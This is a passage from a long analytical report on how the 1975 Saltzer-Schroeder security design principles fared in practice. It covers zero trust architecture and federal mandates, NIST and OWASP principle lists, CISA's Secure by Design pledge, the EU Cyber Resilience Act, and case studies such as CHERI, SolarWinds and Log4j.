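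Google moved its staff in stages. Google's *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* mentions help desks, tools for working out why the system had refused someone, and a publicity campaign. As with Chrome, Google had the advantage of being able to change the applications and the access controls together. It judged the migration successful, but that judgment did not measure how many attacks the new system stopped.

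### One request, step by step

Rose and colleagues wrote *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207) for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards. In their design, a policy decision point decides whether to allow access, and a policy enforcement point opens or blocks the connection. The decision point has two software components: an engine that makes the decision and an administrator that carries it out.

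Suppose a payroll clerk opens the human resources database on a company laptop.

1. A program on the laptop, called an agent, sends her request to the policy administrator, which forwards it to the policy engine.
2. The engine looks up her account and her rights, how she proved her identity, and whether the laptop is a known machine with current security updates. It may also consider the time, her location, her usual behaviour and reports of new attacks.
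3. If the engine approves, the administrator sends the agent and a gateway in front of the database what they need to connect, such as a network address and an encryption key.
4. The agent and the gateway exchange encrypted data. The administrator ends the connection when the clerk finishes, when the session times out, or when a security alert arrives.

The engine can refuse the clerk's request if her laptop lacks an important update, even if her password is correct. Its approval covers only the human resources database, so she needs separate approval to open the company's accounts. An intruder elsewhere on the office network gains no access just by being on it.

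### Anderson's three requirements

Anderson's reference monitor had to be impossible to bypass, impossible to tamper with, and small enough for people to analyse completely. Zero trust comes closest to meeting the first requirement, but an enforcement point controls only the traffic that passes through it. Some old databases can't work with a gateway of their own, so an organization may put one gateway in front of a whole group of machines, which recreates the perimeter model on a smaller scale. Rose and colleagues expected most organizations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defences.

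Tamper resistance is harder to achieve because the policy engine relies on reports from other machines. An attacker who controls the clerk's laptop may be able to make it report that its software is up to date. Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process among the threats to their design.

Zero trust systems are far too large to meet the size requirement. Rose and colleagues describe eight kinds of system that can supply the engine with information or rules, including device monitoring, identity management, digital certificates and activity logs. An attacker who takes over the identity system might create a user whom the engine accepts. Much of this software therefore belongs to the trusted computing base. An organization can keep each gateway simple, but the gateway still follows the engine's decisions.

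The engine may combine its information using a vendor's proprietary formula, which makes independent inspection even harder. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) describes example systems that NIST and its partners built from commercial products. Nobody could realistically produce a proof like seL4's for a collection of products from several companies.

Setting up the mechanism is also a large job. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) lists 91 activities for reaching the Defense Department's basic target, starting with 14 for discovering what is on the network.

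### One decision, many accesses

Rose and colleagues define zero trust in terms of "per-request access decisions", but one of their basic rules is to grant access for a whole session. They add that the system may have evaluated the user only "sometime recently". They wanted to limit the delays that authentication causes.

A web application typically handles this with a session token, which the server issues after a successful login. The browser attaches the token to each later request, and the server accepts it without repeating the full evaluation. If the clerk's browser sends a request every ten seconds for eight hours, the server receives 2,880 requests. If it repeats the full evaluation once an hour, it performs eight evaluations instead of 2,880.

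An ordinary session token lets a system rely on a remembered login check, which is the kind of check Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. The token also has the weakness of a capability, since it works for whoever presents it. An attacker who copies it from a clerk's browser doesn't need her password or the code from her phone, because she has already supplied both. Encrypting the connection doesn't help if he steals the token from her laptop.

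The designer can shorten the token's life so that, in the example, a stolen token would work for at most an hour unless the thief could renew it. The system can also check again when the user requests another resource or behaves unusually, but a thief who imitates the clerk's normal work may not trigger this check. A stronger defence ties the token to a secret key stored in the laptop's hardware. A copied token is then useless on another machine, though malicious software on the clerk's laptop could still use it there.

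Multics forced a new check whenever a file's access list changed. A zero trust system can do something similar by sending its gateways a signal to close a session, but this works only if someone has noticed a problem and the signal arrives promptly.

More frequent checks also interrupt people's work. In November 2026, Greg Bird of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that extra authentication can frustrate employees and that agencies should keep it "as palatable as possible" (MeriTalk, *CISA Official*, 2026). Saltzer and Schroeder called this requirement psychological acceptability, and it limits how far an agency can shorten its sessions.

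### The federal mandate

Executive Order 14028 required civilian agencies in 2021 to move towards zero trust. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then set specific goals for the end of September 2024 in memorandum M-22-09. OMB had described its draft, *Federal Zero Trust Strategy*, as a starting point, not a guide to a mature system.

Congress imposed separate requirements on the Defense Department. All of its components must reach a "target" level of zero trust by the end of September 2027 and an advanced level by fiscal year 2032, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Prepares New ICAM, Thunderdome Procurement Opportunities*.

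In a survey of 300 federal officials, 63 percent said their agencies would meet the requirements by the civilian deadline or earlier (Help Net Security, *Where do federal agencies stand with zero trust implementation?*). Shortly before the deadline, the federal chief information officer, Clare Martorana, said the 24 largest agencies had nearly met it (GovExec, *Major agencies are close to meeting September zero trust deadline*, 2024). In November 2026 Bird said 90 percent of the large agencies had begun implementing zero trust and were well on their way.

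The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, was less positive. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) found that by August 2026 only five of 22 large civilian agencies had fully addressed selected guidance in their planning. The other 17 gave reasons including shortages of staff and money.

FedScoop's headline, *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, overstates what GAO found. GAO assessed plans, so an agency with an incomplete plan may still have good controls in operation, and a complete plan doesn't prove that the controls work.

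Some of the gaps directly affect whether an agency could check every request. GAO's *Information Security* lists a recommendation that the Department of Agriculture fully identify the actors in its computing environment, meaning the people and programs that might request access. Without that list, the department can't reliably tell who is asking. Agencies also have trouble listing their equipment. In a separate audit of networked devices such as sensors and industrial controls, only seven of the 22 agencies had met all the inventory requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GAO* (2026).

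The Defense Department was also far from finished. According to the consultancy KPMG (2025), the department had completed 14 percent of its target activities by the end of 2024. The inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance* (DoD OIG, 2025) found that the department had a strategy but had not finished its policies for weapon systems and operational technology. Seven of the 11 component plans the auditors assessed had all the required elements.

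A GAO review in September 2026 covered 18 major Defense Department business systems. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Fraud Risk Training for Pentagon IT Programs* states that twelve reported using zero trust to some degree and three of the other six said they planned to adopt it. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Fraud, Cyber, Performance Gaps Across $10.3B in DOD IT Programs* states that six had no plans to implement it by the 2027 deadline. These accounts can both be right if three programs intended to adopt zero trust but had no plans to do so by then.

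These figures count plans, activities and programs, but don't measure whether attackers now do less damage. Bird made a similar complaint, urging agencies to test their controls and judge success by how little an intruder could accomplish. The "C2 by '92" policy had the same weakness.

*US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, December 2026) describes a reported breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud computing platform. Experts told Bernstein that zero trust was a moving target. The breach would be evidence against zero trust only if investigators established which controls were in place and how the intruders got past them.

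### Old principle or new label?

Sceptics have good reason to suspect that vendors renamed what they already sold. Balaouras of Forrester, which promoted the idea, writes in *Zero Trust security* that vendor hype made security managers wonder whether the term was just a buzzword. IT Brew's *How John Kindervag got the last laugh on zero trust* (2025) notes that Kindervag himself now works for a security vendor, Illumio. Rose and colleagues also acknowledged that many organizations already had parts of a zero trust architecture.

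But a different design can use old products. Google removed the privileges of its internal network, which changed what a request from inside the office could reach. A company that buys a new login system but leaves its servers open to every machine on the network hasn't made that change. An auditor could check for it by connecting an unknown laptop to the office network and seeing what it can open.

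The zero trust design revives complete mediation, a principle that Richard Smith judged obsolete in 2012, though it usually checks each session, whereas the 1975 principle requires a check on every access. It does much less to revive economy of mechanism. It is uncertain how much of this mediation has reached working federal systems, because GAO reviewed agencies' documents and did not try to break into their systems.

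## Secure-by-design guidance from OWASP, NIST and CISA

Official advice for people who design and build systems is older than the federal zero trust rules, which apply to agencies that run networks. Much of this advice repeats the 1975 principles under other names.

### Generally accepted principles

The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) describes the Orange Book as only an interim stage in writing down sound practice. The Orange Book emphasized secrecy, gave weak support to separation of duty, and gave vendors no credit for exceeding its requirements. The council wanted the field to agree on a standard set of principles, and several organizations tried to write one.

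The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published guidelines in 1992 under headings such as accountability, proportionality and democracy. NIST followed in 1995 and 1996 with statements such as "Computer Security Should Be Cost-Effective". Smith points out in *Security Design Principles* that this advice was for managers, not designers. It would not have helped a programmer decide whether a mail server needed root privileges.

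Between 1996 and 1999 an international group issued several versions of its "Generally Accepted System Security Principles". The group hoped that others would develop detailed rules from them, as accountants do from their own principles, but it apparently ran out of money. A professional association revived the project in 2003 with what Smith calls a cosmetic revision, and that failed too. Smith doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that nobody insisted on these principles the way regulators and investors insist on accounting principles.

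### NIST's two lists of 33

NIST published a more technical list in 2001, and *Engineering Principles for Information Technology Security* (Stoneburner, Hayden and Feringa, 2004) revised it. Several of its 33 principles clearly come from Saltzer and Schroeder. Others deal with networks, including one about isolating systems open to the public from mission-critical resources. Smith notes that a company that depends on internet sales has to ignore this principle.

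*Design Principles for Security*, a 2005 review that also started from the 1975 list, suggests that faster processors and better memory might have removed the performance problems of earlier secure systems. The Spectre attacks later showed that some of the changes that made processors faster had also made them less secure.

In November 2017 NIST withdrew the 33 principles in favour of SP 800-160, a much longer engineering guide. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (Ross, McEvilley and Winstead, 2022) is its current edition. NIST also maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls for federal systems, in which control SA-8 covers engineering principles. An early version of SA-8, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SA-08 Security Engineering Principles*, referred readers to the 2001 list. Since 2020, SA-8 has had 33 optional additions, nearly all of them named principles, but they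 are not the same 33 that NIST withdrew in 2017.

Agencies decide which of the principles apply to them. NIST's standard baselines include SA-8 but none of its 32 additions on security (a 33rd concerns privacy). An agency can therefore satisfy SA-8 without adopting, for example, least common mechanism.

Organizations can also keep using a list after its publisher withdraws it. Alabama OIT's *Guideline 661G2 Security Engineering Principles* (2022) still recommends the 2001 list, more than four years after NIST withdrew it. Tarleton State University's *SA-8* lists the newer names in sequence, miscopying "modularity and layering" as "modularity in layering".

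### What became of the 1975 list

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes free advice on web application security, put a list of ten principles on its wiki. Smith calls the 2012 version a variant of Saltzer and Schroeder's list. The table compares OWASP's ten principles and the current SA-8 with Saltzer and Schroeder's originals.

| 1975 principle | OWASP's wiki list | NIST's SA-8 |
|---|---|---|
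| Economy of mechanism | Keep security simple | Reduced complexity; minimized security elements |
| Fail-safe defaults | Establish secure defaults; fail securely | Secure defaults; secure failure and recovery |
| Complete mediation | None | Efficiently mediated access; continuous protection |
| Open design | Avoid security by obscurity | None |
| Separation of privilege | Separation of duties | Predicate permission |
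| Least privilege | Least privilege | Least privilege |
| Least common mechanism | None | Least common mechanism; minimized sharing |
| Psychological acceptability | None | Human factored security; acceptable security |
| Work factor | None | None |
| Compromise recording | None | Accountability and traceability |

Only least privilege keeps its name in both lists. Fail-safe defaults became two principles, because a program can start with safe settings and still do something dangerous when it fails. For example, if a program assumes that a user is an administrator until a check proves otherwise, and the check crashes, an ordinary user keeps administrator rights.

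Complete mediation changed more in NIST's version. *SA-8 Security and Privacy Engineering Principles* reproduces NIST's text on "efficiently mediated access", under which designers satisfy stakeholders' requirements "within expressed constraints". This leaves room for trade-offs over speed. NIST keeps the original rule under "continuous protection", where it asks for a reference monitor that validates every request.

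NIST kept least common mechanism almost word for word. *SA-8(2) Security and Privacy Engineering Principles*, on myctrl.tools, still includes the warning about shared variables and the credit to Popek. SA-8 has no entry for open design, although NIST follows that principle when it publishes its standard encryption algorithms. SA-8 also includes "economic security", the principle that protection shouldn't cost more than the damage it prevents, which resembles the cost comparison that Saltzer and Schroeder dropped from their 1974 draft.

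OWASP's additions include defence in depth (several independent layers of protection) and reducing the number of places where an attacker can reach a program. Its wiki list omitted complete mediation, least common mechanism and psychological acceptability, but the newer *Developer Guide* restores them under their old names. Many of NIST's additions, such as modular design and layering, are meant to cope with systems far more complex than Multics.

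### CISA turns to the manufacturers

None of these lists settled whether manufacturers or customers should do the work. When a router maker gave every unit the same password, the usual advice was for the customer to change it. CISA launched its Secure by Design program in April 2023, arguing that the manufacturer shouldn't ship such a router. That goes beyond psychological acceptability, because customers have less to set up.

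The program was the voluntary part of a Biden administration strategy to move the burden of security from users to technology companies. In May 2024 CISA introduced a pledge for makers of business software. Each company promised to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals:

- wider use of multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password;
- fewer default passwords;
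- fewer vulnerabilities of whole classes, such as memory errors;
- more customers installing security updates;
- a published policy for outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- detailed public records of vulnerabilities;
- better evidence for customers investigating a break-in.

Some of the goals in CISA's Secure by Design Pledge are close to the 1975 principles. Removing default passwords applies fail-safe defaults, and gathering evidence of break-ins is a form of compromise recording. The goal of reducing entire classes of vulnerability is closer to the methods Saltzer and Schroeder hoped researchers would find for building systems without flaws. Least privilege and economy of mechanism aren't among the goals.

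Sixty-eight companies signed on the first day, and 248 had signed after six months. Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) put the number at about 300 by April 2025. Signing did not demand much. According to CISA, a company could decide how to meet and demonstrate each goal, and could start with a few of its products. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA had originally wanted firmer commitments but industry executives objected.

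In The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, Cable, one of the program's leaders, said that maybe 15 companies, about 6 percent of the signatories, had published reports of concrete, measurable progress by the halfway point. No signatory had reached its deadline yet, and Cable said the number exceeded his expectations. CISA didn't plan to remove companies that did nothing, because it wanted customers to see who had failed to report. It also hoped to find a civil-society group to judge progress independently.

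The published evidence comes mainly from the companies. For example, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to an announcement that the data-storage company Snowflake would block password-only logins by November 2025. This improves the product, but the pledge may not have caused it. In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to get into many Snowflake customers' accounts, which gave the company a strong reason to act anyway.

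### Departures and a cancelled form

Cable left CISA at the end of the Biden administration. In March 2025 the software trade group BSA asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions" in cybersecurity, without naming Secure by Design. In April the program's two remaining senior advisers, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, accepted the Trump administration's resignation offer. CISA's acting director said the agency still supported the principles but that its approach would "evolve".

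CISA didn't formally abolish the program. In December 2025 it presented its annual list of dangerous software weaknesses as part of Secure by Design (*2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, 2025), and in July 2026 an official cited the initiative when CISA published advice on handling vulnerability reports. By then the agency had fewer staff. The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026) repeats an estimate that workforce reductions had affected about a third of CISA's employees.

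The government also gave up a firmer measure. Since September 2022, OMB had required agencies to obtain a signed attestation that a vendor followed certain secure development practices. A common form was ready in March 2024. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) says the Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing rules. On 23 January 2026, OMB's director rescinded the requirement in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). Agencies may still ask for the form, but each now sets its own policy.

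Vought called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He gave no figures for the burden. Lipner, the historian of the Orange Book, who now runs the industry group SAFECode, replied that his group hadn't found the form especially burdensome. Any organization with a mature security program, he said, would almost certainly meet the underlying standard. He complained mainly that the form covered only some of that standard's practices.

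Lipner's answer weakens the argument about cost, but it also suggests that the form changed little at well-run companies. The form's value would have been in exposing or improving less well-run companies, and a signed statement is weak evidence about them. Vought may be right that the requirement's benefits were unproven, but OMB cancelled it less than two years after the form became available, which left little time to find out.

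### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes similar demands legally binding for most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess each product's risks, ship it with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect it from unauthorized access, and limit the ways an attacker can reach it. The product must also record security-relevant activity, and the manufacturer must supply security updates, normally for at least five years.

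The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Most other duties, including those on design, apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that breaks the central requirements risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

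A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €250 million, whereas under CISA's pledge it risked only a missing link on a web page. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* draws a similar contrast with Britain, which has legislated against default passwords on smart devices.

The European duties still leave room for judgment. Manufacturers can assess most ordinary products without an outside examiner, and the requirement to "limit attack surfaces" doesn't specify how far designers must go. Nobody can yet say whether the Act makes products safer, because companies don't have to meet the design requirements until the end of 2027.

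### Did practice change?

OWASP's *Top 10* ranks the main security risks in web applications. Its broken access control category covers failures of complete mediation and least privilege. In a typical case, a customer changes the account number in a web address and sees somebody else's invoice because the server never checks who it belongs to. In 2021 OWASP added a category for insecure design, which covers flaws that correct programming can't fix because the designer left out a necessary protection.

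| Category | 2017 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 5th | 1st | 1st |
| Insecure design | Not listed | 4th | 6th |

OWASP's rankings show only the relative order of problems, so they don't establish that access control got worse and then stayed bad, or that design improved a little. In 2025, insecure design fell two places as misconfiguration and software supply chain failures overtook it, but it could have been just as common as before.

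OWASP also changes its categories between editions. In 2013 it split access control problems between two categories, ranked fourth and seventh, and in 2017 it merged them. In 2025 it added to the merged category a kind of attack that had its own category in 2021. The average share of tested applications with a given access control weakness was 3.81 percent in the 2021 edition and 3.73 percent in the 2025 edition, but these figures are not directly comparable because the first covers 34 types of weakness and the second covers 40.

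The data behind the *Top 10* come from organizations that volunteer their test results, and they cover only what those organizations' tools look for. A scanner can spot a missing security setting more easily than a missing rule about who may approve a refund. OWASP also surveys practitioners to include risks that the test data miss. The *Top 10* shows that access control failures were still common enough to lead the list fifty years after Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, but it can't show whether they became more or less frequent, or whether any guidance made a difference.

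Attackers still rely heavily on mistakes that programmers have long known how to avoid, according to two accounts from 2026. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that most compromises in the US fiscal years 2024 and 2025 came from opportunistic criminals scanning for known flaws. It also reports that 41.5 percent of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belonged to "stubborn" types, which have appeared in an annual list of the worst weaknesses nearly every year since 2019. Lagonsin (2026), in *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits*, gives the same percentage for types that specialists had called "unforgivable" nearly two decades earlier. The two definitions overlap but aren't the same, so it is unclear exactly what the figure measures.

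Many of those flaws were probably in products that companies had designed before signing the pledge, so they don't prove that it failed. They do suggest that ignorance of the advice is seldom the obstacle. Removing memory errors, for example, may mean rewriting a large program in a safer language over several years. The manufacturer pays for that work, while its customers suffer most of the damage from a break-in.

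Outside certification has not reliably closed the gap either. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (2023) examines industrial control products with basic security design failures, many of them trivial, and 74 percent of these products held at least one security certificate. Some certificates covered only part of a product, and many evaluations tested whether security functions worked but not whether they could be bypassed. Windows NT's C2 rating under the Orange Book was similarly limited, since it covered a machine with no network. Because the 2023 study concentrates on flawed products, it can't show how many flaws certification prevented elsewhere.

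CISA also had trouble following its own advice. In 2026 a researcher found keys to the agency's cloud systems in a public code repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem when a journalist asked about it on 15 May. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) says CISA admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined". A federal directive already required civilian agencies to publish a policy for such reports, and the pledge asked software companies to do the same.

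## Which principles lasted: later assessments and the cases compared

The official lists show which principles later writers kept. Richard Smith, who taught computer security at the University of St. Thomas, examined which ones lasted in textbooks and working systems. He had written an introductory textbook to fit two curriculum standards and noticed that its eight principles did not match the eight from 1975. He wrote *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) to explain why.

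### Recognition in textbooks

Smith reviewed twelve textbooks from the previous ten years, which he had found while looking for a course text. He also read curriculum standards, including the six that the US government used to certify university courses. Nearly all the textbooks covered least privilege, usually under that name, but most avoided listing principles. The six government standards referred to principles without listing any.

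The published article names five principles that "still thrive": least privilege, open design, fail-safe defaults, separation of privilege and least common mechanism. Smith's conclusion to a longer version on his website mentions only open design, least privilege and separation of privilege as widely recognized. The other two were less firmly established. Fail-safe defaults often appeared in a narrower form, "deny by default". People followed least common mechanism mostly by accident, because computers had become cheap enough that strangers no longer had to share one.

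Smith thought simplicity, complete mediation and psychological acceptability had not thrived. Companies sell new versions by adding features, and each feature makes the product more complex. He called complete mediation "sensible but obsolete" because a packet filter, a virus scanner and a spam filter might all examine an email, and none of them had enough information to make the whole decision. As for psychological acceptability, users had never followed the rules about passwords, and only an expert could predict what a change to a file's permissions would do.

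Work factor and compromise recording, the two principles that Saltzer and Schroeder doubted, had done better. The advice on password and key lengths was based on work factor, and Smith called compromise recording, in the form of event logs, an essential feature of every secure system.

Textbook coverage shows only which principles are recognized, however, and a student who learns the phrase "least privilege" may still write a server that runs as root. Smith, in *Teaching with Design Principles*, accepts that developers rarely apply such principles uniformly, and thinks the lists work best in classrooms. His choice of principles also depended on what he wanted from a textbook, including short, memorable phrases.

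Explicit credit to the 1975 paper is a poor guide to how far its ideas spread. *SoK* (2024), a review of 148 papers on secure defaults, found only two that cited it by its full title. About 7 percent, or roughly ten papers, mentioned Saltzer and Schroeder together. Some designers did work directly from its list of principles. Peter Gutmann adapted the list in 1995 for Cryptlib, a library of encryption functions. *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030* (2024) describes this as the first time the principles were applied to designing security functions for other programmers to use. *Don't forget your classics* (2021) finds that Gutmann's version strongly influenced later cryptographic libraries.

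### Rewriting the list

Saltzer himself revised the principles in a textbook, *Principles of Computer System Design* (Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009). The book kept open design, complete mediation, fail-safe defaults, least privilege, economy of mechanism and least common mechanism. It dropped separation of privilege, one of the three that Smith considered most widely recognized, from its security principles. It also replaced psychological acceptability with "least astonishment", the principle that protection should behave as its users expect.

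Saltzer and Kaashoek described complete mediation as the primary underpinning of a system's security three years before Smith called it obsolete. They also extended it to require that a system check, besides authority, that a request came from the person it names and that nobody altered it on the way. Computers on a network need these checks because requests reach them over lines that strangers may control.

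Saltzer and Kaashoek added three principles that bear on security:

- "Minimize secrets" asks for few secrets, which are easier to replace when they leak.
- "Adopt sweeping simplifications" applies to systems in general. Smith thought it reflected a retreat from overall simplicity, but Saltzer and Kaashoek use it to introduce economy of mechanism, which they still want so that people can inspect the code line by line.
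- "Design for iteration" tells designers to assume they have made mistakes and to prepare to find and repair them.

Design for iteration is the largest departure from 1975. It calls for tamper-proof logs, alerts about unusual activity, and a workplace that rewards staff for reporting break-ins. The 2009 book therefore covers compromise recording even though it isn't on the list. Smith made a similar change in the 2016 edition of his textbook, adding "trust, but verify" because modern systems keep changing after their designers finish.

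Saltzer and Kaashoek also warned that an open design does little good unless the right people read it. The committee behind WEP, an early wireless security standard, charged its members a substantial fee, which apparently kept security researchers away. Researchers found several flaws as soon as they examined the finished standard.

In his lecture slides, *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, listed what he thought Saltzer and Schroeder had overlooked. He wanted designers to attack their own systems, use several layers of defence and plan how to recover from failures. He also wanted them to consider cost, since nobody should buy a $10,000 firewall to protect $1,000 worth of trade secrets. He later moved this point to the front, and *Security Principles* (Wagner, 2021) begins with "Security is economics".

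Wagner's slides also stress that users must accept the need for protection, which goes beyond ease of use. Engineers who fully understand a firewall may still connect a modem to get around it because it interferes with their work.

Neumann (2017), in *Fundamental Trustworthiness Principles*, considered all ten of the original principles still relevant. This is compatible with Smith's findings, since a principle can be relevant and still be neglected. Neumann's full list of 27 adds "intentional use", which requires a program with several rights to specify which one it is using for each action. This is meant to prevent the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its own legitimate right on behalf of someone who lacks it. The AppArmor flaws disclosed in 2026 worked this way, letting an ordinary user trick a privileged program into changing security profiles. Least privilege alone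 may not prevent such an attack, because the program may need the right for its normal work.

Neumann also gave examples of principles that conflict. Single sign-on, which lets an employee log in once and use many systems, is convenient but weakens complete mediation and separation of privilege. An intruder who gets past that one login may reach everything behind it. Making a system tolerate hardware faults can roughly double its size. The designer can't remove this complexity, so Neumann recommended organizing it well.

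### The principles and the hardware

Karger and Schell, in their retrospective, describe lessons from Multics that the industry ignored. Earl Boebert, another Multics veteran, made a similar complaint in a 2004 conference speech. Shapiro (2004), in *Extracting the Lessons of Multics*, replied that economics explained the industry's choices better than bad taste did. Honeywell announced Multics commercially in 1973, when departments were starting to buy their own smaller computers. Multics was expensive, and its owners could not move it to the cheaper machines because it depended on special hardware for segments and rings.

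Shapiro also argued that secure systems didn't need that hardware, and that two privilege levels and standard memory protection were enough. KeyKOS, a later operating system, achieved comparable security on ordinary microprocessors. seL4's design supports this view, since it also relies on a single boundary between the kernel and ordinary programs. Multics' rings were therefore only one way to apply the principles, and its commercial failure is weak evidence against them.

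Economics is a weaker explanation for why later systems copied only some parts of Multics. Shapiro notes that the Multics file system and virtual memory spread widely, but that neither Unix nor Windows kept its main security features or successfully replaced them. According to Saltzer and Kaashoek, manufacturers designed personal computers for one person working alone and left out protection to keep the price down. When owners connected the machines to the internet, designers had to add protection to software that was already in use.

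The internet had a similar history. Its designers considered encryption, but doing it in software would have caused unacceptable delays, and the necessary hardware was expensive and subject to US export controls. Most early users were cooperative academics, so leaving it out did little harm at first. After the internet opened to commerce in 1994, businesses and their customers faced a risk that earlier users could tolerate.

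CHERI, a research project by SRI and Cambridge University, puts more protection back into the processor. A program reads and writes memory through capabilities, each of which grants specific rights to a specific area of memory. The program can reduce those rights but can't increase them, and the processor invalidates any capability that the program tampers with. Designers can therefore confine parts of a program without giving each part its own process, which OpenSSH had to do. Older programs can run alongside those that use the new protection.

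Neumann matched almost every principle on his list to a feature of CHERI. He helped design CHERI, so he was partly judging his own work, and his assessment describes a prototype. It is good evidence that the principles can guide the design of a modern processor, but not that manufacturers will sell a processor designed that way. DARPA was funding the work, which it had extended from four years to eight. CHERI's instruction set did not address covert channels.

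### The list as a standard of judgement

Critics can also use the principles to assess a proposed system. Client-side scanning checks files on a person's own phone or computer for forbidden material and reports what it finds. In August 2021 Apple proposed to look for known images of child sexual abuse among photos that users were sending to its iCloud service. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, tested the idea against the 1975 principles. (This Anderson is Ross Anderson, not the author of the 1972 Air Force report.)

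They found conflicts with most of the principles. Whoever supplied the target images would become part of the phone's trusted computing base, which violates economy of mechanism. A security failure could affect every user, which violates least common mechanism. The target images are illegal to publish, so the public could not inspect them and the design could never be fully open.

Apple had tried to follow separation of privilege. It would search for an image only if child-safety organizations in two jurisdictions had supplied it. Apple could see nothing until a device had 30 matches, which an employee would then review. Abelson and colleagues replied that a government could press Apple to change these rules. They added that two friendly governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could submit the same images, in which case requiring two jurisdictions would add little protection.

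The principles helped Abelson and colleagues identify whom a phone's owner would have to trust, but could not settle whether catching more offenders would justify the risk. Abelson and colleagues also stretched the original meaning of psychological acceptability when they used it to object to placing a spy in somebody's private device. Saltzer and Schroeder had wanted protection that people could use correctly without effort. Apple delayed its plan and may have abandoned it.

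*Better Call Saltzer & Schroeder* (Das Chowdhury, Tahaei and Rashid, 2022) applies the Saltzer–Schroeder principles to two disasters, the SolarWinds attack and the Log4j vulnerability. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders hid malicious code in a signed update to Orion, a network management program. Log4j is a library that Java programs use to record events. An attacker could get a vulnerable program to log specially written text, which made Log4j contact the attacker's server and run the code it sent back.

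Das Chowdhury and colleagues used official reports to work out the steps of each attack and what could have stopped them, then matched each remedy to a principle. They concluded that both cases involved neglect of fail-safe defaults, economy of mechanism, complete mediation and least privilege. Orion, for example, had extensive rights on its customers' systems, and nothing blocked its unexpected outgoing connections. Log4j's developers later turned off the dangerous lookup by default.

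Fail-safe defaults and least privilege were on Smith's list of thriving principles, so these cases support the distinction between recognizing a principle and practicing it. Matching cases to principles took a lot of judgment, though. For example, Das Chowdhury and colleagues treated missing code reviews as a failure of economy of mechanism, but a company can also neglect to review a small, simple program.

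### The cases side by side

The table gives one or two examples for each principle. "Given up" includes cases in which the designers never applied it.

| Principle | Adopted | Given up | What was gained | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | seL4 | Multics' ring 0; the Linux kernel | Speed, features and drivers | Users exposed to kernel bugs |
| Fail-safe defaults | SELinux | Chrome's filter for files from other sites | Mislabelled websites kept working | Users whose private files the filter missed |
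| Complete mediation | Multics; SELinux | Company networks with a perimeter | Less checking inside the network | People whose credit reports thieves copied |
| Open design | Chromium | Secret formulas in zero trust products | Vendors' trade secrets | Customers who could not inspect them |
| Separation of privilege | Logins with a second proof of identity | A payroll system one employee could misuse alone | Presumably, quicker changes | Her employer, about $300,000 |
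| Least privilege | OpenSSH; Android | Plug-ins in early Chrome | Flash kept working | Users whose files a hijacked plug-in could read |
| Least common mechanism | Chrome's Site Isolation | Shared caches and branch predictors | Faster processors | Cloud customers and web users |
| Psychological acceptability | OpenSSH; Chrome's file uploads | The Orange Book's labelled systems | Tighter control of secrets | Staff who could not answer some emails |
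| Work factor | Passwords and encryption keys | Routers that all had the same password | Presumably, simpler manufacture | Customers who never changed it |
| Compromise recording | Orange Book systems from C2 upwards | Multics file dates that an intruder could reset | Restored backups kept their dates | Sites that relied on the dates |

Smith's verdict on complete mediation looks too harsh. SELinux was already checking accesses when he wrote, Android adopted it soon afterwards, and the US government later ordered its agencies to check requests inside their networks. But he was right that no single device on a network can make the whole decision, and even zero trust systems often rely on an earlier check.

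Smith's verdict on least common mechanism now looks too optimistic. He reasoned that cheap computers had ended the need to share, but cloud companies rent parts of one machine to customers who don't know each other. Spectre showed that one customer might learn another's data through a shared processor.

OpenSSH and Chrome are also evidence against Smith's view that designers had abandoned psychological acceptability. Both added protection without giving users new tasks. They did this partly by hiding the protection, so they did little to help people choose correct file permissions, the problem that concerned Smith. The cases mostly support him on simplicity. seL4 is the clearest success, and its proofs have depended heavily on public money.

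In most rows of the table, the people who suffered the consequences of a decision had not made it. They could usually notice an inconvenience but not a risk. Military staff noticed immediately when a labelled system stopped them from replying to an email, and commercial customers could refuse to buy one. A cloud customer has no comparable way to notice that a processor is leaking data.

### Four explanations for adoption

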